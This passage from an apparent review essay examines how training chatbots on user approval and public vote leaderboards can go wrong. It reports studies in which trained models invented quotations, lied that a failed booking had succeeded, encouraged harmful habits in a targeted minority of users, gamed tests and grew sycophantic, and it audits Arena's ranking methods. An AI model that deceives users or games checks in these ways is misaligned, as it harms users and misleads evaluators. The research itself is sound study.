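| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after | All mistaken judgements, before and after |
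|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the second row, people became less accurate than a coin toss. The trained models had learned to invent convincing statistics and quotations, to quote selectively from the passage, and to argue consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the original model often contradicted itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests, while the original model's passed 58%. The evaluators quickly caught the error in the original model's program but approved the trained model's.

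Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the correct answers and on the full sets of program tests. The models then gave more correct answers, and people approved wrong answers far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning always produces misleading answers; here, they came from rewarding what looked right to people in a hurry.

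The policies in the study had only about 7 billion parameters, and stronger ones would get more of these questions right. More time would also have helped the evaluators. But Arena voters and people who press a thumbs-up don't have to check anything, so evaluators with three minutes and a financial incentive may have checked answers more carefully than most chatbot users do.

### When a few users reward harmful answers

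Average approval can also hide harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

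In another setting, users talked about harmful habits as if to a therapist. The researchers made only some of them respond well to encouragement of the habit, and described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage the habit, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not call these users gullible. After training with 2% of such users, the model did no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which contained few of the cues that triggered its harmful advice.

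Two remedies had limited success. The researchers mixed in existing safety data, up to 75% of the total, but in the therapy setting this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. It also improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. The researchers also had a second AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of their trips instead.

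The simulation shows that a small number of users who reward harmful advice may be enough for a policy to learn to give it, provided that the policy can identify them. It cannot show how many real people reward such advice. Users' messages and stored memories contain information that the policy can use to identify them. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the policy usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

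El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found similar trade-offs when language models competed for simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. These are relative changes, so the largest may partly reflect a low starting point. The audiences were also simulated, whereas real customers and voters can find out about a lie and punish it later.

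### Do people prefer the less accurate assistant?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people respond to assistants that differ in their readiness to agree. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, telling one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable, and giving the fourth no special instructions. When the researchers challenged each version's answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was still right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%.

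About 400 people then each used one version, either to discuss political questions such as a ban on single-use plastics or to get comments on their emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. A developer who optimised for these ratings would therefore move away from the most accurate version. But the two agreeable versions did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one.

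The participants never saw the factual questions on which the versions differed so much. The plastics debate had no correct answer, so users may have objected to the accurate version's manner rather than its accuracy. An equally accurate but more tactful assistant might have done better. Neither the quality of the final emails nor the number of people who changed their opinions differed significantly between versions. Naveed and Fain changed only the instructions, so the study measures what people approve of, not what training on their approval would produce.

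### Sycophancy that comes before preference training

Training on approval may get too much of the blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open models at each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate good responses, and preference training teaches it to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. For two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, a last stage rewarded answers that passed a program's check.

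The table gives the results of two of the three tests. One measures how often a model agrees with an opinion the user has stated, and the other measures how often it abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

| Test and model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Agrees with opinion: OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
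| Agrees with opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Abandons correct answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons correct answer: OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Across all three tests, preference training increased it in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came in the last stage of OLMo 3's training, where agreement with opinions rose by almost 12 points even though the rewards did not depend on anyone's approval.

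Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data responsible for the sycophancy. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. For all three models, the four datasets that triggered it most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this is suggestive and doesn't prove the data caused the behaviour. They argue that developers, who choose this data, may bear more responsibility than users, who supply the preferences.

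The finding limits what we can conclude from a chatbot's sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out crowd approval as a cause. The study examined standard preference datasets, not live thumbs ratings. Developers also often use existing chatbots to write the responses for supervised fine-tuning, so a new model could pick up the effects of an earlier model's training on approval at that stage. As the theory of amplification predicts, a model that already agrees with users 92% of the time has little room to become more agreeable. OpenAI's update, by contrast, made an existing chatbot noticeably worse within a single release.

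### Approval as one reward among several

Developers can reply that they don't need to train on approval alone, since other rewards can cover accuracy and safety. OpenAI finds a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong, and people's enjoyment of an assistant is a legitimate part of its quality. On this view, the GPT-4o update failed because it balanced the rewards badly.

The best evidence on proportions comes from Han and colleagues, who trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three, but varied the weight on hearts. Users then sent each version at least a million messages.

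| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 28 more in every 100,000 replies, but the drawbacks of training on them affected all the other replies too. Both versions trained on hearts also became somewhat less safe and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, particularly when the user's message was unclear.

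Giving hearts a higher weight can cause a sudden change in behaviour, because a trick that lowered the total score can start to raise it. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, and a needless goodbye lowers a reply's helpfulness score by 0.2 and raises its hearts score by 0.8. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the total changes by −0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.06, so training discourages the goodbye. With a weight of 0.3, the total changes by +0.10, so training encourages it. The effect reverses at a weight of 0.175. Other tricks would have different thresholds, and developers can't calculate the threshold for a trick they haven't noticed.

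To avoid the known problem of rewarding length, the researchers checked that the hearts reward depended little on it, and the trained versions' replies stayed within 2% of their previous length. But the policy learned to say goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart.

Han and colleagues regard the weight of 0.1 as a healthy balance, but they tested only two weights above zero. The right weight also depends on the scale of each reward, so another developer could not simply copy theirs. They used a reward model's score to measure helpfulness. The hearts reward also tended to penalise justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. The researchers tried to filter these refusals out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

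They suggest that future work count hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is already high, so that charm could no longer make up for a useless reply. This would probably stop the goodbyes, which a helpfulness model can easily classify as unhelpful. It would do less to prevent the invented quotations in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, because a helpfulness model trained on hurried human judgements might score them highly too.

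## Audits of a public leaderboard built on votes

A public ranking gives developers another reason to optimise for crowd approval, because a high rank brings publicity and customers. The best-known ranking of AI models is run by Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Auditors have asked how precise the ranking is, which qualities in an answer win votes, and whether all developers compete on equal terms.

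### From a battle to a rank

Arena calls each comparison a battle. Visitors who can't choose after the first pair of answers can keep chatting with both hidden models until one seems better. To turn the votes into scores, Chiang and colleagues removed conversations that mentioned the name of a model or company, then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the remaining votes. Arena pairs some models far more often than others, so they gave more weight to votes on pairs that Arena was less likely to pick.

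Arena then stretches the scores onto the scale that chess players use:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

One unit of an ordinary Bradley–Terry score equals about 174 points on this scale. A model that leads another by 20 points should win 52.9% of the votes that name a winner between them. It should win 64% with a lead of 100 points and 76% with a lead of 200.

Each score has a 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance variation in the votes. For a model with n votes in fairly even battles, the interval extends about 680/√n points on either side of the score, or about 15 points with 2,000 votes and 5 points with 20,000.

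Arena uses the intervals to give every model a rank spread, from the best to the worst place it could plausibly hold. A model's best place is one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst place is one more than the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Two models count as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) published the scores for the week ending 18 October. The last column below applies the formula to them.

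| Place in the overall text ranking | Model | Score | Votes | Battles the leader should win against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1525 ± 9 | 4,892 | – |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 8 | 6,272 | 52.6% |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1504 ± 3 | 79,415 | 53.0% |
| 16 | Kimi K3 Max | 1488 ± 5 | 30,351 | 55.3% |
| 27 | GLM-5.3 Max | 1478 ± 5 | 20,049 | 56.7% |

Gemini's interval starts at 1516 and Claude Opus 5.5's ends at 1515, so only Gemini ranks first. Claude Opus 5.5 could rank anywhere from second to ninth or lower. But the model in 27th place should still win 43% of its battles with Gemini, so a user who switches from that model to Gemini would often prefer the old model's answer.

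The intervals cover only random variation, not a bias that most voters share.

### What the early expert check found

In the 2024 check by Chiang and colleagues, Arena voters usually agreed with the experts but favored GPT-4-Turbo over GPT-3.5-Turbo by a smaller margin. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate was 76.3% among voters, compared with 82.5% and 89.4% for the two experts. If ties are ignored, the voters' rate corresponds to a lead of about 200 Elo points, and the experts' average to about 315.

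Random voting mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%. This makes the gaps between models look smaller but leaves their order intact, which is one reason a ranking can be more reliable than the individual votes behind it.

The order of models on a leaderboard can also depend on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues had another model judge GPT-4 against Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 30 questions from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Both models are now out of date, but an overall score still averages over topics, so different questions can change the ranking even if the models stay the same.

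### Style control

Random mistakes don't explain why some small models ranked above larger ones that many users thought were better. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether length and formatting were responsible. LMSYS was the research group that ran the site at the time. It added four measures of style to the formula, namely length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists:

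P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β is a model's score, z is the difference between the two answers on one measure of style, and γ is the effect of that measure on votes. For length, the calculation starts from:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then put the four measures on a common scale to compare their effects.

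The fitting procedure finds the β and γ values that together best explain the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, γ₁ captures that advantage and the scores of long-winded models fall. Length had by far the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer by that amount would win 56% of battles between equally good models, an advantage worth about 43 points.

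The table gives some models' overall ranks before and after the adjustment. Several models share a rank because LMSYS reported ties.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

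Three models that shared sixth place ended up fourteen places apart. Formatting also mattered more than one would expect from its small coefficients. Adjusting for formatting alone moved GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length alone did. Long answers tend to have more headings and lists, so a formula that includes both length and formatting can attribute much of their shared effect to length.

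LMSYS acknowledged that the method is observational. A worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the adjustment may then remove some credit that the model deserved. The adjusted score estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. It doesn't measure accuracy, and it accounts only for features that someone has thought to include. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* after noticing that newer models were becoming more expressive. By then, developers had had time to learn what voters liked. Wang and colleagues' work on WorldPM also found that style helps predict Arena's votes.

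### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The leaderboard score Meta reported, 1417, was for a different version, which a Meta executive called an "experimental chat version" in an announcement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison.

After users complained, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. According to The Decoder (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized […] to optimize for human preference". Arena also changed its policies and added the downloadable version to the ranking. That version ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

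Meta had labelled the model as experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta said it was experimenting with many variants. Voters really did prefer the experimental version's answers, but readers were likely to take its score as evidence about the version they could download.

Chat-tuned versions also do well on Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, another ranking built on votes. In a version from early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chat model tied for first place, while GPT-5.2 set to medium reasoning came 11th. GPT-5's chat model came 8th, and GPT-5 set to medium reasoning came 24th. The chat models may be better for casual questions, but someone choosing a model for difficult work would need to know which version the ranking describes.

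### Private tests

A much broader audit of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, was already under way when Llama 4 came out. It examined data on about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. They began the project after one of those models seemed to be getting fewer battles than its rivals.

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. The researchers collected battles between January and March 2025 and asked each unfamiliar model who had trained it. Models can answer that question wrongly, so the counts are estimates. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4 and 10 from Google over the whole period. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for image understanding. They found no private variants from academic labs.

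Developers didn't have to publish the scores of these variants, so a developer could test many, release the one with the highest score and keep the others secret. This is called selective disclosure, and it can mislead readers even if every battle is fair.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

A small simulation shows the problem. Give every variant the same true score of 1400, add a random error to each, and keep the highest result. The size of the error depends on the number of votes, with a standard error of about 347/√n points. Over many repetitions, the average winning score exceeds the true score by these amounts:

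| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +6 | +4 | +2 |
| 10 | +17 | +10 | +5 |
| 27 | +22 | +13 | +7 |
| 50 | +25 | +14 | +8 |

The variants are equally good here, so the whole gain is luck. A single score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of 27 scores, the one the developer picks, is nearly always too high.

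Real variants also differ in how much voters like them. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The best of 20 will score about 48 points above the average on Arena. About 45 of those points reflect a real difference in what voters prefer, and the other 3 are luck that would disappear with new votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation in which testing 20 variants adds about 50 points, although its summary gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants. The researchers also tried the strategy on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

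The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce, given intervals of roughly 20 points either side. The 38-point gap between the different versions probably reflects a real difference as well as chance. In either case, a developer can gain several places by choosing which score to publish.

### Unequal data and missing models

Developers also gain from Arena's questions. A company that runs its own model receives every question Arena sends it. If another firm hosts the model, the developer must rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample of the model's battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data, and Google 19.2%. It put the combined share of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, at 29.7%, and that of another 41 models, whose developers also share the means to rebuild them, at 8.9%.

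Part of the difference came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, individual Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Private testing also increased a developer's share.

Old questions can help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To test the value of such data, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same amount of training, each with a different share of examples from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena.

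| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, fell slightly. The researchers conclude that training on Arena data produces gains that are specific to Arena. However, MMLU's multiple-choice questions would not detect better writing or a better grasp of what users want, which could account for some of the improvement on ArenaHard.

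The last complaint in the audit was about models that stopped appearing. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped receiving battles, including 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of the others.

Removing a model can distort its rank because the questions keep changing. Russian questions rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but was removed in 2023 would keep a score based almost entirely on other languages. Removing a model can also affect the ranks of those that remain, because the formula uses shared opponents to compare models that never meet. In one simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing a single model halfway through changed the order of all four. The researchers chose the win rates in that simulation, so it doesn't show how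 much removals affect Arena's ranking.

### Arena's reply

LMArena accepted some of the recommendations and disputed most of the findings. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it promised to mark retired models and to say explicitly that every developer may test several variants. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until that model had collected 2,000 new votes.

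**The gain from private testing.** LMArena objected that the simulated gain of 100 points depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. Its estimate is close to the 14 points in the table above, so LMArena is probably right about the part of the gain that comes from luck. It also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. The researchers see the same process as a way to fit a model to LMArena. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the chosen variant is the one that LMArena's voters like most but may not be the best for other purposes.

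**Identical models with different scores.** Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals for the two copies of the same model overlapped, so they were statistically tied. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection to selective disclosure, because a developer who discloses only the best score benefits from differences of this size.

Arena said any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, counting image models, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The researchers said Cohere had submitted private variants only to study the practice and had never done so before. Whether smaller developers knew they could test many variants at once remains in dispute. Arena's promise to state the rule explicitly suggests the rule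 had not been clear enough.

**The share of open models.** Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of its battles, not the 8.8% given in the audit. The figures differ mostly because the lower one excludes models such as Llama, which people can download but not rebuild from scratch. The audit's two categories of open model add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

**How often models appear.** Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, to make the site more useful to visitors, and said that the largest laboratories often have several of them. This explains why the shares are unequal. Chiang and colleagues had proposed a different method, which would favour the pairs of models whose results were most uncertain.

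**Training on Arena data.** Arena replied that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human voters, so the experiment did not show that a model would rise on the real leaderboard. The researchers had used ArenaHard because its rankings reportedly had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. Arena's objection is still reasonable, because a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of questions.

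LMArena did not agree to the audit's first recommendation, which was to publish the scores of every private variant. It said that it had always published results only for models that the public can use. Without those scores, outsiders can't calculate how much any developer gained from choosing among its variants. LMArena has since released the code that calculates its rankings, including a feature that reweights models with few battles. Anyone can use the code to check the calculations on the data that LMArena publishes, but according to the audit, those data leave out private battles.

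### How few votes can change a rank

Even without private testing, a few votes can separate two places. Near a 50% win rate, one point on Arena's scale corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of win rate. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol ranked eighth for coding questions with a score of 1545 from 911 votes, while the second-place model had 1551. Turning about eight of its losses into wins would have closed the gap. Gemini 4 Argon led the same ranking by 11 points after 1,233 votes, and changing about 20 of its results would have removed its lead.

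Established models' scores are much more stable than those of new models. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than 20,000 votes in the coding ranking, so about 30 results would have to change to move its score by one point. Most of the weekly movement at the top therefore comes from new models. The rank spread shows how uncertain a model's rank is, but headlines usually give only the rank.

Small margins also make deliberate manipulation a concern. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites several studies that found dishonest voters could raise or lower a model's rank at low cost, because people can sometimes recognise a model even when its name is hidden. Arena's defences include checks for automated visitors, limits on votes from one internet address, and a search for unusual voting patterns.

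Chiang and colleagues tested an early version of that search on 25 ordinary users and 25 who had typed repetitive or meaningless questions. At its stricter setting, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them from the second group. It missed the other 12 in that group, mainly people who behaved strangely only some of the time. A careful manipulator would presumably be even harder to detect, and outsiders have little chance to look for one in the published data because Arena removes suspicious votes before releasing it.

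### From research project to business

Arena has grown considerably since the audit. By 21 August 2026, its text ranking alone covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026). In January, LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reported 50 million votes across text, images, video and other categories.

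It has also become a company that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service for businesses, laboratories and developers (LMArena, 2025). In a press release, LMArena (2026) names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with, and says they use its evaluations to improve their models. Annualised revenue passed $30 million in December 2025 and reached $100 million in June 2026. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍*.

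This creates a conflict of interest, because Arena's customers want high rankings and its reputation depends on treating everyone alike. There is no public evidence that payment affects anyone's rank. But the audit's questions about private testing matter more now that developers can buy detailed feedback from the same community whose votes decide the ranking.

Arena has also begun to measure things that preference votes can miss. According to Mehr News, it added a factuality measure in 2026 that extracts checkable claims from answers and verifies them. IT之家 describes a new alignment ranking that checks whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Voters who don't check the work could easily reward a false claim that it is finished.

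A separate ranking covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. It reports percentages instead of chess-style scores, including how often users confirmed that a task had succeeded, the balance of praise and complaints, and how well the agent followed directions. In the week of the October figures, IT之家 listed these overall results:

| Place | Agent | Net improvement |
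|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.5% ± 4.6% |
| 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 13.1% ± 2.4% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.7% ± 2.1% |
| 7 | Gemini 4 Argon | 9.3% ± 2.4% |

The intervals of the first three overlap, so their order is uncertain. Gemini 4 Argon led the text ranking but was seventh here and ninth for building web pages. Some entries use different reasoning settings in different rankings, so the comparison is rough. Still, readers have good reason to check the ranking for their own task as well as the overall one.

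### Predicting votes before people cast them

In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's score in under an hour, before many people have voted. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its own votes and uses it in four steps:

1. It takes real questions from recent battles, along with an answer that another model gave to each.
2. The new model answers the same questions.
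3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new one.
4. Arena adds these predicted votes to the human votes on other models and calculates the new model's score in the usual way.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to the models that arrived later. The resulting ranking correlated with the ranking from live votes at above 0.98. In comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the right winner over 90% of the time when the true gap was above 10 points, and every time when it was above 15. Arena labels the scores as AutoEval results and updates them when enough people have voted.

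Testing on later models is sound because the reward model could not have memorised votes on them. The result is good evidence that AutoEval predicts how Arena's voters will rank ordinary new models, at least for a few months after its training data ends. Arena calls human preferences a moving target, so the reward model will need regular retraining.

Even with a correlation of 0.98, AutoEval's errors can be large enough to reorder the top models. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 50 points and AutoEval's errors have one of 10. The correlation would then be 50/√(50² + 10²), or 0.98. Errors of that size could easily reorder the models in second to tenth place in the October text ranking, which were only 13 points apart. AutoEval is therefore better suited to separating strong models from weak ones than to picking the best of several close models, which is consistent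 with its own accuracy figures.

The correlation also can't validate the votes, because a reward model that copied the voters' biases would predict the votes just as well. Checking whether the ranking tracks accuracy requires a standard that doesn't come from votes. In *Correct Looks Better* (2026), Remeli and Hardt compare rankings from pairwise preferences with rankings by accuracy on questions with known answers, and argue that the preferences do reveal which models are more accurate. Arena could use its factuality measure to check its own voters in a similar way.

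Arena's objection to the ArenaHard experiment also applies here. ArenaHard's rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but Arena did not accept that a model trained to do well on one would do well on the other. AutoEval is better grounded because it was trained on human votes and uses recent questions, but its correlation of 0.98 also comes from models that nobody had trained or selected to score well on it. Han and colleagues' reward model also predicted real users' hearts well, yet a chatbot trained to maximize its scores learned to say needless goodbyes.

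Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the best models from a large pool before a full test with voters. This would make it much easier to try many variants. If a developer compared 100 variants that voters liked equally, and AutoEval's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer would appear about 25 points better than average. Collecting more predicted votes on that variant would not correct an error caused by bias in the reward model, but live votes would.

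A stricter test would train models against AutoEval and then have people vote on the results. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which Arena's team used several reward models to train different chatbots and collected 12,190 blind votes on battles between them. That design can detect a reward model that predicts existing votes accurately but leads a chatbot to write answers people like less.

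## Tests of better ways to count votes

More votes reduce random error, but they don't remove the advantage of being listed first or correct a mistake that most voters share. Some researchers have therefore tried to count votes differently. Arena's style control and the off-topic answers that Rosset and colleagues added to their training data are two examples. Other researchers have adjusted each vote for the conditions in which someone cast it, asked voters to predict each other's answers, required agreement between people who usually disagree, or kept the votes of different communities separate.

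### Adjusting for position and earlier votes

Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, tried to correct existing Stack Exchange votes for position bias and herding. Their method, CVA for short, estimates how people would have voted if every answer had appeared under the same conditions. It starts with a formula for the chance that a vote is positive:

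P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

- q is the quality of the answer, which the method has to estimate.
- R is the share of earlier votes on the answer that were positive.
- L is the answer's length relative to the others.
- D is its position on the page, with 1 at the top.

λ, ν and β measure how strongly earlier votes, length and position affect voters. The fitting procedure finds the values that best explain the recorded sequence of votes, with one λ and one β for the whole community. The method then averages the predicted votes over the positions and vote histories found across the site, while leaving the answer's text and length as they are.

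If β is 1 and the other three terms add up to 1, a vote has an 82% chance of being positive when the answer is at the top, 79% when it is second and 75% when it is ninth. Upvotes are slightly harder to get in lower positions, so an upvote there counts as slightly better evidence of quality.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two answers that each receive three upvotes in the same sequence, with answer A always first and answer B always second. Their vote scores are equal, but CVA gives B a quality of 0.486 and A 0.466. In another example, both answers stay in the same position and end with a vote score of zero. One gets three upvotes followed by three downvotes, while the other gets alternating upvotes and downvotes. CVA gives the first answer −0.146 and the second −0.118, because downvotes that go against a run of upvotes count for more.

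The researchers tested the method at scale on simulated votes, for answers whose true quality they had set, and on real votes from the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities. Nobody knows the true quality of the real answers, so the researchers used GPT-4o's ratings of their helpfulness as the standard. The table shows how well each ranking matched that standard in six communities, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

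| Community | Simulated quality: vote score | Simulated quality: CVA | GPT-4o rating: vote score | GPT-4o rating: CVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| React (part of Stack Overflow) | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Ask Ubuntu | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| MathOverflow | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Politics | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Philosophy | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Code Golf's discussion site | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

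The simulation is a weak test because Liu and colleagues generated the votes with CVA's own formula. It shows that CVA can recover quality if people vote as the formula assumes, but not whether they do. Even so, CVA did only slightly better than the Chinese Voting Process, an earlier method that corrects for herding but not position. On the politics site, tau was 0.488 for CVA and 0.483 for the earlier method.

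On the real votes, CVA matched GPT-4o's ratings better than vote scores did in about 80% of the communities, but the agreement was still low. A tau of 0.26 means CVA put about 63% of pairs in the same order as GPT-4o, ignoring ties, compared with 54% for vote scores. GPT-4o may also share some of the voters' biases, such as a liking for thorough-looking answers, and no experts checked its ratings. A second check, against the sentiment of readers' comments, gave similar results, but the two checks overlap because GPT-4o's input included those comments when it rated the answers. Sentiment is also an odd measure of correctness, since a comment that corrects a small error in an excellent answer may sound negative.

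CVA predicts whether a vote will be positive, but not whether a reader will vote at all. More data of the same kind would not fill this gap, because Stack Exchange doesn't record who read an answer without voting. Much of the benefit of a high position comes from being read, and an answer at the bottom of a long page may have almost no votes to adjust. The fitting procedure then keeps its estimated quality close to zero. CVA also assumes that length is the only feature that affects both an answer's treatment and its votes. If a gold badge impresses voters, as Dev and colleagues found, CVA will count some of the badge's effect as quality.

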